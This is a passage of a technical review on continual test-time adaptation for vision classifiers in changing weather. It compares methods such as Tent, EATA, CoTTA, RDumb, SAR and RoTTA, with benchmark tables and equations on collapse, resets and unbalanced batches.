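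Tan and colleagues also ran the methods on the earlier segmentation task, which uses real street scenes in fog, night, rain and snow. The network went through the four conditions ten times without a reset. The unadapted network's average score was 56.7%. Tent's score fell from 56.6% in the first round to 48.6% in the last, while EATA's fell only from 56.9% to 56.2%. EATA prevented the damage but gained almost nothing from adapting, compared with the 30-point improvement on synthetic corruptions. EATA-C averaged 61.6% over the ten rounds, so improvement is possible in real weather.

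### Adding layers instead of changing them

Another way to protect what a network has learned is to freeze all of it, including its normalisation layers. *Buffer layers for Test-Time Adaptation* (Kim, Han and Hwang, 2025) does this and adds small convolutional layers, called buffer layers, alongside the network's early stages. Each buffer layer's output is multiplied by a learned factor and added to the network's own activations. Only the buffer layers are trained, and they can use the loss of Tent, EATA or other methods.

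The main benefit in their tests is with small batches. The figures are percentage error rates on CIFAR-10-C for a wide ResNet, whose error without adaptation was 43.5%. "Usual" means the method updates the normalisation layers.

| Batch size | New statistics only | Tent, usual | Tent, buffer layers | EATA, usual | EATA, buffer layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.9 | 82.6 | 37.1 | 45.5 | 35.4 |
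| 4 | 31.9 | 51.4 | 29.1 | 34.2 | 29.0 |
| 16 | 30.9 | 23.1 | 20.3 | 21.0 | 19.9 |

Buffer layers prevent Tent's failure with batches of two, though at that size new statistics alone do better than either buffered method. Buffer layers don't help every network. On ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50 and batches of 16, they raised Tent's error from 63.6% to 71.0%. On CIFAR-100-C with batches of two, a larger network using Tent and buffer layers had an error of 91.9%, about twice that of the unadapted network.

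Kim and colleagues report that the design is highly resilient to forgetting because the original weights stay intact. While the buffer layers are active, however, they also alter the activations of clean images, so the network can misclassify a clear road even though its original weights have not changed. The intact weights guarantee the original predictions only once the software switches the buffer layers off.

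Tent offers nearly the same guarantee, because the vehicle can reload the source values of the few numbers that changed, as with DUA. But both remedies work only once the vehicle has detected that the fog has cleared. EATA's penalty is useful because it needs no such detection and limits the damage during the seconds or minutes before anything triggers a reload.

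## Long streams, weight restoration and resets (CoTTA and RDumb)

EATA's penalty keeps a network near its source weights but never restores them. CoTTA (continual test-time adaptation) and RDumb do, and neither requires information about whether the weather has changed. CoTTA restores a small random share of the weights after every batch, while RDumb restores all of them after every thousand batches. Both address the case of a vehicle that keeps adapting for days through successive kinds of bad weather.

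### How errors build up

Training a network on its own predictions reinforces its mistakes. When the corruption changes, more of those predictions are wrong, so training reinforces more mistakes. The network is then less accurate when the next corruption begins, and it produces even worse training targets.

Wang and colleagues, who designed CoTTA, recorded this decline in Tent on CIFAR-100-C. Tent did better than updating the normalisation statistics alone on the first three corruptions, but worse on every later one. On the last, JPEG compression, its error was 90.4%, compared with 41.2% for a network that never adapted.

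Press and colleagues reproduced the effect in a model with only two input features. One feature separates two classes, and the corruption adds noise mostly to the other. The network normalises both features, multiplies each by an adjustable scale, and feeds them to a fixed linear classifier. Tent adjusts the two scales to make predictions more confident. Accuracy rose and stayed high when the added noise had a variance of 4, but at a variance of 25 it rose at first and then fell. It fell because Tent increased the scale of the noisy feature, and large values of any feature produce confident predictions, whether or not that feature helps separate the classes.

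Entropy is low at the end of the failed run, so a vehicle that monitored only its adaptation loss would not detect the failure. Monitoring the size of the adapted weights would not give early warning either. Press and colleagues found that the weights of a real ResNet-50 grew noticeably only after accuracy had collapsed.

Studies disagree on whether Tent collapses on the easier CIFAR-10-C. Press and colleagues saw no collapse after 100 million images. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* reports an average accuracy of 20.1% over 3 million images, far below the source model's 56.5%. The optimiser may explain the difference. The second study used Adam with a learning rate of 0.001, while Press and colleagues list plain gradient descent with a rate of 0.00025 for Tent.

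### The three parts of CoTTA

CoTTA keeps two copies of the network, a student that learns and a teacher that supplies its training targets. Both start with the source weights. For each batch, the software takes four steps:

1. The teacher classifies the images, and its answers are the vehicle's predictions.
2. The student takes one gradient step to bring its own predictions closer to the teacher's.
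3. The teacher's weights $\theta'$ move slightly towards the student's weights $\theta$.
4. A random selection of the student's weights returns to their source values.

The third and fourth steps are

$$\theta'\leftarrow\alpha\theta'+(1-\alpha)\theta,\qquad \theta\leftarrow M\odot\theta_s+(1-M)\odot\theta,$$

where $\theta_s$ stands for the source weights and $M$ is a list of zeros and ones, one per weight, each equal to 1 with probability $p$. The symbol $\odot$ means that the multiplication runs weight by weight.

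Averaging makes the teacher steadier than the student, so one bad batch has little effect on the next targets. To improve the targets further, the teacher classifies 32 randomly altered copies of an image and averages the results. It does this only when the source model's confidence in its prediction is low, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of a large shift. They found that altering images the source model classified with high confidence could reduce accuracy.

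Unlike Tent, CoTTA trains every parameter. It can therefore correct more, and it also has far more to lose.

### How long a change survives

The averaging factor $\alpha$ is usually 0.999, so the influence of one student state on the teacher halves after $\ln 0.5/\ln 0.999\approx693$ steps. Wang and colleagues give a restoration probability of 1%. At that rate, half of the student's weights have returned to their source values at least once after $\ln 0.5/\ln 0.99\approx69$ steps. Press and colleagues describe CoTTA with a probability of 0.1%, which is also the default in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework*. The table converts these half-lives to time for batches of 64 and a camera that supplies ten frames a second.

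| Mechanism | Half-life in steps | Images | Driving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher averaging, 0.999 | 693 | 44,000 | 74 minutes |
| Restoring 1% of weights per step | 69 | 4,400 | 7 minutes |
| Restoring 0.1% of weights per step | 693 | 44,000 | 74 minutes |

Restoration does not stop a weight from drifting, because the next gradient step can push it away again. But it does limit the drift. If every step moves a weight by $\delta$ in the same direction, its average displacement $D$ settles where one push and one chance of restoration cancel:

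$$D=(1-p)(D+\delta)\quad\Rightarrow\quad D=\frac{1-p}{p}\,\delta .$$

When $p$ is 1%, the weight ends up an average of 99 update steps away from its source value, however long the stream lasts. When $p$ is 0.1%, the average rises to 999 steps, which may be too far to prevent a collapse.

The teacher changes slowly. After one ImageNet-C corruption (782 batches of 64 images), its starting weights still make up 46% of the weight average.

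### CoTTA over 15 corruptions

Wang and colleagues tested a wide ResNet on the CIFAR-10-C corruptions in sequence at severity 5, adding CoTTA's parts one at a time. Contrast was the 12th corruption and JPEG the 15th. The figures are error rates in per cent.

| Method | Gaussian noise (first) | Contrast | JPEG (last) | Mean of all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 72.3 | 46.7 | 30.3 | 43.5 |
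| New statistics | 28.1 | 12.6 | 27.3 | 20.4 |
| Tent, reset before each corruption | 24.8 | 12.1 | 24.2 | 18.6 |
| Tent, never reset | 24.8 | 20.3 | 24.9 | 20.7 |
| Averaged teacher | 27.2 | 13.1 | 19.9 | 18.3 |
| Averaged teacher and altered copies | 24.5 | 13.6 | 18.7 | 17.4 |
| Full CoTTA, with restoration | 24.3 | 10.6 | 17.3 | 16.2 |

Restoration makes almost no difference at the start of the stream but lowers the error on the later contrast corruption by three points, as expected if it limits the accumulation of errors. CoTTA also outperforms the version of Tent that is given the starting point of each corruption.

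On ImageNet-C, averaged over ten orderings of the corruptions, CoTTA reduced a ResNet-50's error from 82.4% to 63.0%. Tent reduced it to 66.5%, and new statistics reduced it to 72.1%. In the segmentation test on real street scenes, Tent's score declined from round to round, while CoTTA's score in fog was 70.9% in the first of ten rounds and 70.8% in the last.

Wang and colleagues present restoration as a way to preserve source knowledge, but they evaluate the network only on the stream. Their results show that CoTTA keeps working through 15 corruptions, but they don't show whether it still classifies clean images well.

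### A stream of 7.5 million images

Press and colleagues suspected that such tests were too short to expose a slow collapse, since joining the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions end to end gives only 750,000 images. The corruptions also differ so much in difficulty that accuracy may fall because the next corruption is harder rather than because the network is damaged. And they change abruptly, whereas fog usually thickens gradually.

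Their benchmark, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), applies two corruptions to every image, each at one of 21 severity levels from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25. To move from fog to snow, the software repeatedly lowers the fog or raises the snow by one level, choosing a path that keeps an unadapted ResNet-50's accuracy close to a fixed target. This required knowing the difficulty of every combination in advance, so Press and colleagues tested 5,000 images at each of the 441 severity combinations for each of the 210 ordered pairs of corruptions, 463 million images in all.

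The targets are about 34% accuracy for CCC-Easy, 17% for CCC-Medium and 2% for CCC-Hard. Each target has nine runs, one for each combination of three corruption orders and three speeds of change (1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images per step along the path). Each run has 7.5 million images, equivalent to nearly nine days of continuous video at ten frames a second.

CCC keeps difficulty constant, which makes a collapse easy to recognise. It also means that the stream never returns to clean images, so CCC cannot measure how a network copes with such a return.

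The table gives mean accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-50 in batches of 64.

| Method | 15 corruptions end to end | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New statistics | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| EATA without its penalty | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
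| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

EATA without its penalty and CoTTA both looked safe on the shorter stream but fell below the source model's accuracy on CCC. Three other methods that train on their own predictions fell below it at every level of difficulty. Of the earlier methods that change learned weights, only EATA with its penalty stayed above the source model throughout. On a vision transformer, however, it scored 38.5% on CCC-Medium, compared with 42.0% without adaptation, and strengthening the penalty lowered the score further.

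New statistics, which carry nothing over between batches, never collapsed. On CCC-Medium they beat every method in the table except EATA and RDumb.

### RDumb

RDumb selects images the way EATA does, drops the penalty, and reloads the source weights every 1,000 steps. It has no other protection against collapse, yet it beat EATA on all four streams above. Press and colleagues also compared the two on CCC-Medium with nine architectures. RDumb was ahead by an average of 4.5 points on seven and behind by a quarter of a point on the other two.

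Resets work because adaptation is fast and collapse is slow. On four corruptions that Press and colleagues set aside for tuning, the network reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps, and then declined more slowly than it had improved. The exact interval mattered little within a broad range:

| Steps between resets | 125 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
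| Accuracy, % | 42.1 | 44.4 | 46.0 | 46.7 | 46.5 | 46.4 |

EATA's penalty acts at every step, including the early ones, when the network's weights most need to change. Press and colleagues tried a penalty strength of 100 instead of EATA's usual 2,000. This raised EATA's accuracy to 46.7% on the shorter stream, level with RDumb, but lowered its average on CCC from 30.8% to 29.3%. Tuning the penalty on the shorter stream would therefore have led to the worse setting for the longer one.

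RDumb can also do worse than the unadapted source model. On CCC-Hard with a Swin transformer, its accuracy was 8.0%, compared with 9.3% without adaptation. Resets limit how long damage can last, but adaptation can still lower accuracy between them.

### What a reset discards

When RDumb resets a ResNet-50, it discards the learned scale and shift parameters. The normalisation statistics still come from the current batch, so accuracy drops to roughly the level reached with those statistics alone. On CCC-Medium, that level is 27.9%, compared with RDumb's average of 38.9%. A vision transformer has no batch statistics, so a reset returns it to the source model.

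Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, measured the short-term effect of RDumb's resets on CCC-Hard by comparing accuracy in the ten batches before each reset with accuracy in the ten after it. About 40% of the resets lowered accuracy, by an average of 11.6 points, and the rest raised it by an average of 4.3 points. On average, a reset lowered accuracy by about two points in the short term, but RDumb uses resets to prevent a much larger loss later.

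After a harmful reset, the network needed 214 batches on average to regain its earlier peak, or 23 minutes of driving at ten frames a second. This figure is probably somewhat high, because Lim and colleagues required the network to match the best of the ten earlier batches, and a single batch of 64 images can score well by luck.

Timing decides whether a reset removes useful knowledge or accumulated mistakes. A reset just as fog gives way to snow loses little useful knowledge, since much of what the network learned about fog no longer applies. In the middle of a long fog, a reset discards adaptation that the vehicle still needs. RDumb resets at fixed intervals, regardless of when the corruption changes. With 782 batches per corruption, its first three resets come 218, 436 and 654 batches into a corruption, and the fourth comes only 90 batches after a change.

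Lim and colleagues tested this by giving each corruption in CCC a random duration. They applied resets to ROID, a method that blends some of the source weights back in as it adapts. On one order of corruptions in CCC-Hard, periodic resets raised ROID's accuracy from 9.6% to 14.0% when the corruptions changed at regular intervals, but lowered it from 16.5% to 16.0% when the corruptions changed at random intervals.

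### Choosing when and what to reset

Lim and colleagues propose Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR), which looks for a typical sign of collapse, a network that assigns most images to a few classes. For each batch, the software averages the class scores over all images and turns the averages into probabilities $\hat p_c$. It then computes

$$C_t=\sum_c \hat p_c\log\hat p_c .$$

This is the negative of the entropy. With 1,000 classes, it is −6.91 when the average prediction is even and rises to 0 when a single class takes everything. ASR resets the network when $C_t$ rises above its own running average $\bar C$. The share of layers it restores, counted back from the output, is

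$$r=0.5+20\,(C_t-\bar C),$$

up to a maximum of 1. An excess of 0.01 restores 70% of the layers, and an excess of 0.025 restores them all. The early layers often keep their adaptation because, according to earlier work that Lim and colleagues cite, damage from wrong labels begins near the output.

ASR also adds a penalty like that of elastic weight consolidation. It pulls important weights towards an average of earlier adapted weights, whereas EATA's penalty pulls them towards the source model. ASR's penalty is meant to recover what the network learned about previous corruptions rather than to protect its accuracy on clean images.

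The figures below are accuracies in per cent, averaged over nine runs.

| Method | Resets | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EATA without its penalty | None | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| EATA without its penalty | Every 1,000 steps (RDumb) | 49.5 | 39.4 | 9.8 |
| EATA without its penalty | ASR | 51.2 | 41.9 | 17.1 |
| ROID | None | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ROID | Every 1,000 steps | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
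| ROID | ASR | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

Lim and colleagues report the last improvement on CCC-Hard as 44% over the previous best, or 6.8 percentage points. The classifier still misclassifies nearly four in five images. On the easier levels, the gain over periodic resets is two or three points.

Much of the gain comes from keeping the early layers. In a test with ROID on one run per level, mean accuracy was 35.4% when every layer was restored, 37.9% when the last half was always restored, and 38.3% when the share restored varied. Lim and colleagues chose ASR's settings on 5% of a CCC-Hard run that is also one of the nine test runs and is used in these comparisons. The overlap is too small to account for the nine-run results, but it makes the 0.4-point difference between restoring the last half and restoring a variable share hard to interpret.

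The trigger has no margin above the running average, so once the average settles, ordinary variation between batches can reset a healthy network. Lim and colleagues argue that these false alarms do little harm, and in one test, making resets easier to trigger raised accuracy.

The advantage of keeping some adaptation is clearest when corruptions return. Lim and colleagues repeated four severe corruptions 20 times. ROID with periodic resets scored 35.6% in the first round and 35.8% in the last, while ROID with ASR rose from 35.7% to 43.0%. This experiment measures memory of earlier target domains, but their comparisons do not test the network on clean images.

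Some of Lim and colleagues' figures conflict with those of Press and colleagues. On CCC-Medium, EATA without its penalty scores 19.0% in one study and 1.1% in the other. With the penalty, EATA falls below the source model on CCC-Hard according to Lim and colleagues (0.8%) but not according to Press and colleagues (8.7%). The two studies agree closely on RDumb. The implementations differ. For example, Press and colleagues estimated EATA's importance values from the first 2,000 corrupted images instead of from clean ones. Such details evidently determine whether a method close to collapse actually collapses, and periodic resets make them matter less.

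### A teacher that never changes

CoTTA's averaged teacher was supposed to stop errors from building up. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework* argues that it only delays them. Writing out the teacher's update over $n$ steps gives

$$\theta'_n=\alpha^n\theta_s+(1-\alpha)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha^{n-i}\theta_i .$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.999, less than 0.001% of the teacher comes directly from the source model by the end of the 750,000-image stream. The rest is an average of student states, with all their mistakes, and it supplies the targets for the next student. (CoTTA's restoration step, which this formula leaves out, returns some source values through the student.)

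The paper proposes setting $\alpha$ to 1, so that the teacher always keeps its source weights. The student's predictions become the output, and the student still learns because the two networks receive differently altered versions of each image. The paper tests this with the whole of CoTTA and with two losses on their own, one that trains the student to match the teacher's predictions and one that is contrastive. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-50, and the CCC column is from one CCC-Medium run.

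| Method | Teacher | ImageNet-C once | ImageNet-C 20 times | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New statistics | None | 31.4 | 31.4 | 27.3 |
| Matching predictions | Averaged | 27.3 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| Matching predictions | Fixed | 28.8 | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| Contrastive loss | Averaged | 35.5 | 22.1 | 5.8 |
| Contrastive loss | Fixed | 35.4 | 36.9 | 31.8 |
| CoTTA | Averaged | 36.8 | 52.8 | 8.3 |
| CoTTA | Fixed | 31.7 | 35.4 | 26.3 |
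| RDumb | None | 40.0 | 41.7 | 37.0 |

A fixed teacher prevents the collapse in every case here. But with the matching loss, the student does no better than new statistics alone, so the training adds risk without any benefit. The contrastive loss adds a few points. RDumb beats every fixed-teacher method in the table on all three streams.

CoTTA is the best method on ImageNet-C repeated 20 times but one of the worst on CCC. The repeated stream shows the network the same corrupted pictures 20 times, and CoTTA may have more capacity to benefit from this repetition because it trains every weight. CCC also reuses photographs, but with new crops and new mixtures of corruptions. A vehicle's camera never records exactly the same frame twice, so CCC seems the better benchmark for that setting.

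The paper also varied CoTTA's restoration probability on the repeated streams. On ImageNet-C, accuracy was 53.5% without restoration, 52.8% at 0.1%, and 24.8% at the 1% that Wang and colleagues report. On CIFAR-10-C, restoring 10% of the weights per step worked best, giving 73.1% accuracy. So the benefit that Wang and colleagues found on a single pass through CIFAR-10-C does not reliably carry over to repeated streams. One possible reason is that random restoration mixes source and adapted values within a layer, and weights trained to work together may not work in such a mixture.

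To track accumulated errors, the paper counts negative flips, which are images that the source model classified correctly and the adapted model gets wrong. Their share grew in most experiments with averaged teachers but stayed level when the teacher was fixed. This count comes closer to measuring source forgetting than accuracy does, because it isolates what the source model could do and the adapted model no longer can. But it uses only images from the stream, so it does not show how the adapted model performs on clear roads.

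### Correcting predictions instead of weights

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Correction Helps*, leave the whole network frozen. Their method, Gain-Aware Intervention (GAIN), stores one centre per class in the space of the network's final features, along with a shared measure of spread. The centres start at the classifier's own weights and move as images arrive. For a new frame, GAIN works out how likely each class is from the distances to the centres, which gives a proposed correction $\hat q$ to the source prediction $s$. The output is a blend,

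$$p_c\;\propto\;s_c^{\,1-\lambda}\,\hat q_c^{\,\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ runs from 0 (keep the source prediction) to 1 (replace it).

To choose $\lambda$, GAIN computes a second, more cautious estimate that accounts for uncertainty about some centres. It then picks the blend with the best expected logarithmic score under that estimate. In an invented case, the source model gives a frame probabilities of 0.6 for lorry and 0.4 for car, the proposal is 0.2 and 0.8, and the cautious estimate is 0.4 and 0.6. Keeping the source prediction has an expected score of −0.754, and replacing it with the proposal has −0.778. A blend with $\lambda=0.45$ matches the cautious estimate and scores −0.673, so applying part of a correction can help even when applying all of it would do harm.

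GAIN updates the centres with its blended predictions, giving less influence to those to which the source model assigns a low probability. Mistakes can still build up in the centres, but they cannot change the model's weights.

On ImageNet-C at severity 5, GAIN raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 44.2% to 61.9% over the 15 corruptions without a reset. CoTTA reached 45.2% and ROID 60.8%. GAIN's calibration error was 6.0%, close to the source model's 5.4%. Applying every correction in full gave an accuracy of 58.6%, and a constant half-strength blend gave 59.7%, so the choice of $\lambda$ accounts for about two points of the 17.7-point gain. GAIN also ran 16 times as fast as CoTTA. Over ten repetitions of the corruptions, its accuracy was 61.9% in the first round and 62.5% to 62.6% in the rest.

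That is good evidence of stability, but ten identical rounds are an easier test than CCC, and Zhang and colleagues do not report a result on CCC. These streams also do not include a return to clean images. As with buffer layers, switching off the correction restores the source model's exact predictions. But while the correction is on, a vehicle leaving fog compares its first clear frames with class centres that it learned in fog. The published update only adds evidence to those centres, so they are likely to move back more slowly the longer the fog has lasted.

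## Adaptation on working systems: ordered frames, time limits and hostile inputs

Benchmarks usually mix the classes at random and supply each new batch only after the network has finished adapting to the last one. A motorway camera may record nothing but lorries for a minute, and it delivers 30 frames a second whether or not the software has kept up. Where many people share one classifier, someone may also submit images intended to make it fail.

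### A batch with only one class

Suppose one channel responds to lorries. Its activations average 4 on lorries and 0 on cars, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The table shows what happens when the layer normalises with the current batch's statistics.

| Batch | Mean | Standard deviation | Average lorry afterwards | Average car afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half lorries, half cars | 2 | 2.24 | +0.89 | −0.89 |
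| Lorries only | 4 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Cars only | 0 | 1 | – | 0 |

An average lorry in a batch of lorries produces the same value as an average car in a batch of cars, so later layers cannot use this channel to tell lorries from cars, even in clear air. Statistics stored from a balanced training set would keep the two classes apart.

Yuan, Xie and Li (2023), in *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios*, measured the damage on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5. They ran through the 15 corruptions in batches of 64 images, ordered so that a few classes dominated each stretch. The table's figures for shuffled images come from the CoTTA experiment described earlier, which used a wide ResNet with the same unadapted error. All figures are error rates in per cent.

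| Method | Shuffled images | Ordered images |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.5 | 43.5 |
| New statistics | 20.4 | 75.2 |
| Tent, never reset | 20.7 | 86.0 |
| CoTTA | 16.2 | 83.2 |

Tent halves the error on shuffled images but doubles it on ordered ones, to nearly the 90% error rate of random guessing. The two experiments also present the corruptions in different orders, but that can hardly explain so large a gap, since recomputing the normalization statistics for each batch carries nothing over between batches and still fails on ordered images.

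### SAR: small, mixed and unbalanced batches

Group and layer normalisation avoid this failure because they treat each image separately. In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) found that networks with these layers handled small, mixed and unbalanced batches better, but that Tent could still make them collapse. Under heavy noise, a ResNet-50 with group normalisation eventually assigned every image to the same class. As the collapse began, the gradient norm rose sharply, then fell almost to zero. Niu, Wu and colleagues concluded that a few images with very large gradients caused the collapse.

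Their method, SAR (sharpness-aware and reliable entropy minimisation), adapts the scale and shift parameters as Tent does, with three safeguards. It skips images whose prediction entropy exceeds EATA's threshold, which removes many of the large gradients. An entropy threshold is easier to tune than a limit on gradient length because gradients vary in scale between networks and corruptions, while entropy always lies between 0 and $\ln C$ for $C$ classes.

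Some confident images also have large gradients. To limit their effect, SAR looks for parameters $\theta$ in a flat part of the loss, where a bad step changes little. It minimises the worst entropy within a small distance $\rho$ of the current parameters:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}E(x;\theta+\epsilon),\qquad \hat\epsilon=\rho\,\frac{\nabla_\theta E(x;\theta)}{\lVert\nabla_\theta E(x;\theta)\rVert}.$$

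The software approximates the worst point by moving a distance $\rho=0.05$ uphill to $\theta+\hat\epsilon$. It computes the gradient there and applies it to the original parameters. Flatness helps because a stray step then raises the loss less. For example, a step of 0.05 from the minimum raises a steep loss of $50\theta^2$ by 0.125, but a flatter loss of $0.5\theta^2$ by only 0.00125.

As a last safeguard, SAR resets the network to its source parameters when the running average of the entropy falls below a small threshold. Entropy this low suggests collapse, because a collapsed network makes every prediction with near-total confidence.

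Niu and colleagues tested adaptation on three difficult streams from ImageNet-C at severity 5: images sorted by class, images arriving one at a time, and all 15 corruptions shuffled together. The figures are mean accuracies in per cent.

| Network | Stream | No adaptation | Tent | EATA | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalisation | Sorted by class | 18.0 | 2.1 | 0.9 | – |
| ResNet-50, group normalisation | Sorted by class | 30.6 | 22.0 | 31.6 | 37.2 |
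| ResNet-50, group normalisation | One at a time | 30.6 | 21.5 | 36.5 | 34.5 |
| ResNet-50, group normalisation | Mixed corruptions | 30.6 | 13.4 | 38.1 | 38.3 |
| Vision transformer | Sorted by class | 29.9 | 47.3 | 49.9 | 58.0 |
| Vision transformer | One at a time | 29.9 | 47.7 | 46.6 | 56.3 |
| Vision transformer | Mixed corruptions | 29.9 | 16.5 | 55.7 | 57.1 |

SAR has higher average accuracy than the unadapted network in all six tests, but it reduces accuracy in some cases. When images arrived one at a time, it lowered the ResNet's accuracy in fog from 33.6% to 25.7%, while raising the transformer's from 47.2% to 68.1%.

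The safeguards also differ in how much they help. On the transformer with sorted images, skipping uncertain images raised Tent's accuracy from 47.6% to 53.1%, and the search for flat regions raised it to 54.5%. The reset raised it to 58.2%, entirely by helping the network recover on snow and frost. *Adapt in the Wild*, a 2025 extension of SAR, reports a smaller gain from the reset when images arrive one at a time, from 55.7% to 56.4%. The reset made no difference on the ResNet with sorted images.

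Low entropy reveals a complete collapse but is a poor guide to less severe failures. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran DeYO, a later entropy-based method, five times on zoom blur with one image per batch, changing only the random seed. The final entropy was between 0.241 and 0.249 in every run, yet accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy reached only 34.6%. They propose adapting several sets of normalisation parameters at once and combining the predictions. On a vision transformer, this gained 2.2 points over DeYO, but it requires running several adapted versions of the network.

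### RoTTA: a balanced memory

Yuan and colleagues' method, RoTTA (robust test-time adaptation), keeps batch normalisation but changes which images supply its statistics. It stores 64 recent images and divides the space equally among the classes the network predicts. After each batch, RoTTA adds the means and variances of the stored images to a running average with a weight of 5%. The network normalises new frames with this average, so a minute of frames showing lorries has much less influence on the statistics.

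When an image arrives and its class already has its full share, it competes with the stored image of that class that has the highest score

$$\mathcal H=\frac{1}{1+e^{-A/N}}+\frac{U}{\ln C}.$$

Here $A$ is the image's age, counted in later arrivals, $N$ is the size of the memory and $U$ is the entropy of the prediction. The software discards the image with the higher score. With ten classes, a new frame with an entropy of 0.90 scores $0.5+0.39=0.89$. A stored frame that is 64 images old and has an entropy of 0.10 scores $0.73+0.04=0.77$, so the software discards the new frame. If the new image's class is below its share but the memory is full, the software compares the new image with one from the most common class.

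RoTTA then trains a student network on the stored images, using targets from an averaged teacher, as in CoTTA. Training changes only the scale and shift parameters. An image that arrived 64 images ago counts about half as much as a new one.

On the ordered CIFAR-10-C stream, RoTTA had an error of 25.2%, compared with 43.5% for the unadapted network. Replacing any one of its parts made it worse than no adaptation. The error rose to 75.4% when the network used the statistics of the current batch, to 47.1% when it trained on the stream directly instead of the memory, and to 78.2% when plain entropy minimisation, which is Tent's loss, replaced the teacher and student. Tent's loss can therefore fail even on well-chosen images.

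### What the memory should keep

Even a memory balanced across classes can hold redundant images. Ten consecutive frames of one lorry fill ten places but carry little more information than one frame. In *GoTTA be Diverse*, Alhuwaider, Alsaedy and colleagues (2026) compared several rules for choosing which images to store, using each with a range of adaptation methods. Their own rules, called GoTTA, balance the classes and also reject near-duplicates. One of them, FPS, finds the most similar stored image of the same predicted class and replaces it only if the new image has a better age-and-confidence score and is different enough from the other images stored for that class.

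The table gives accuracy in per cent on an ordered CIFAR-10-C stream without resets, where the unadapted network scored 56.5%.

| Rule for the memory | New statistics, 32 images | RoTTA, 32 images | New statistics, 64 images | RoTTA, 64 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 24.8 | 50.1 | 24.8 | 50.1 |
| Latest images only | 72.6 | 68.9 | 76.1 | 75.5 |
| RoTTA's own rule | 71.5 | 69.2 | 75.5 | 75.2 |
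| FPS | 76.1 | 73.9 | 76.5 | 75.5 |

Rejecting near-duplicates gains four or five points over RoTTA's own rule when the memory bank holds 32 images. The difference almost disappears at 64, so an engineer with enough memory for that many can use the simplest rule.

Keeping only the last 32 images raises accuracy from 24.8% to 72.6%, which is odd because in an ordered stream those images are about as unbalanced as the current batch. Adding a memory probably also changes how the network updates its statistics, for example by averaging them over time, and that may matter more than the choice of images. Even with a memory, Tent, EATA, SAR and CoTTA never scored much above 25%, whichever rule they used to choose images.

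The standard rules measure diversity by comparing lists of class probabilities rather than pictures, so two very different lorries count as duplicates if the network gives them the same probabilities. On ImageNet-C, where the memory has 64 places for 1,000 classes, RoTTA scored 38.7% with both its own rule and the best of the GoTTA rules. On a benchmark of video clips, RoTTA scored 34.2% with FPS and 24.2% with its own rule.

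### AR-TTA and real driving data

On corruption benchmarks, the classifier's accuracy starts low, so adaptation has a lot of room to improve it. *AR-TTA* (Sójka, Cygert and colleagues, 2023) tested adaptation where the source model still works well. The study trained a ResNet-50 on the first training sequence of CLAD-C, a set of real road images recorded by day and night, and adapted it over the remaining five. For SHIFT-C, which comes from a driving simulator, it trained a source model on clear daytime scenes and tested it in other weather and at other times of day. All figures are accuracies in per cent, and "class average" gives rare and common classes equal weight.

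| Method | CLAD-C, day | CLAD-C, night | CLAD-C, all images | CLAD-C, class average | SHIFT-C, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen source model | 86.2 | 73.1 | 81.7 | 54.1 | 93.4 |
| New statistics | 71.1 | 69.6 | 70.6 | 41.7 | 86.0 |
| Tent | 71.4 | 70.3 | 71.1 | 40.1 | 82.7 |
| EATA | 71.2 | 69.6 | 70.6 | 41.8 | 86.1 |
| CoTTA | 71.1 | 73.2 | 71.8 | 38.6 | 78.6 |
| SAR | 71.2 | 69.6 | 70.6 | 41.7 | 86.0 |
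| AR-TTA | 86.4 | 75.3 | 82.6 | 54.0 | 93.7 |

Every earlier method lost about ten points on CLAD-C. Most of the loss came by day, when the source model needed the least help. CoTTA matched the source model at night, but only just. (SAR ran on a network with batch normalisation, which its designers advise against, so this is a poor test of SAR.)

AR-TTA trains a student and an averaged teacher, and adds two precautions. It stores a small set of labelled source images and blends each test image with one of them, mixing the labels in the same proportion, so the student keeps practising on correct answers. It also blends stored and new normalisation statistics according to how far apart they are:

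$$\beta=1-e^{-\gamma D}.$$

$D$ is the distance between the current statistics and those of the new batch, $\gamma$ is a constant, and $\beta$ is the weight of the new batch. When little has changed, $D$ is near zero and the source statistics stay in place. AR-TTA averages $\beta$ over time, so one unusual batch has a limited effect.

Most of the improvement on CLAD-C came from changing how the statistics were handled. A plain teacher and student scored 70.6%, and adding the variable blend of statistics raised this to 82.2%. Stored images and image blending together added only 0.4 points. The older methods had failed mainly because they replaced statistics that were nearly right.

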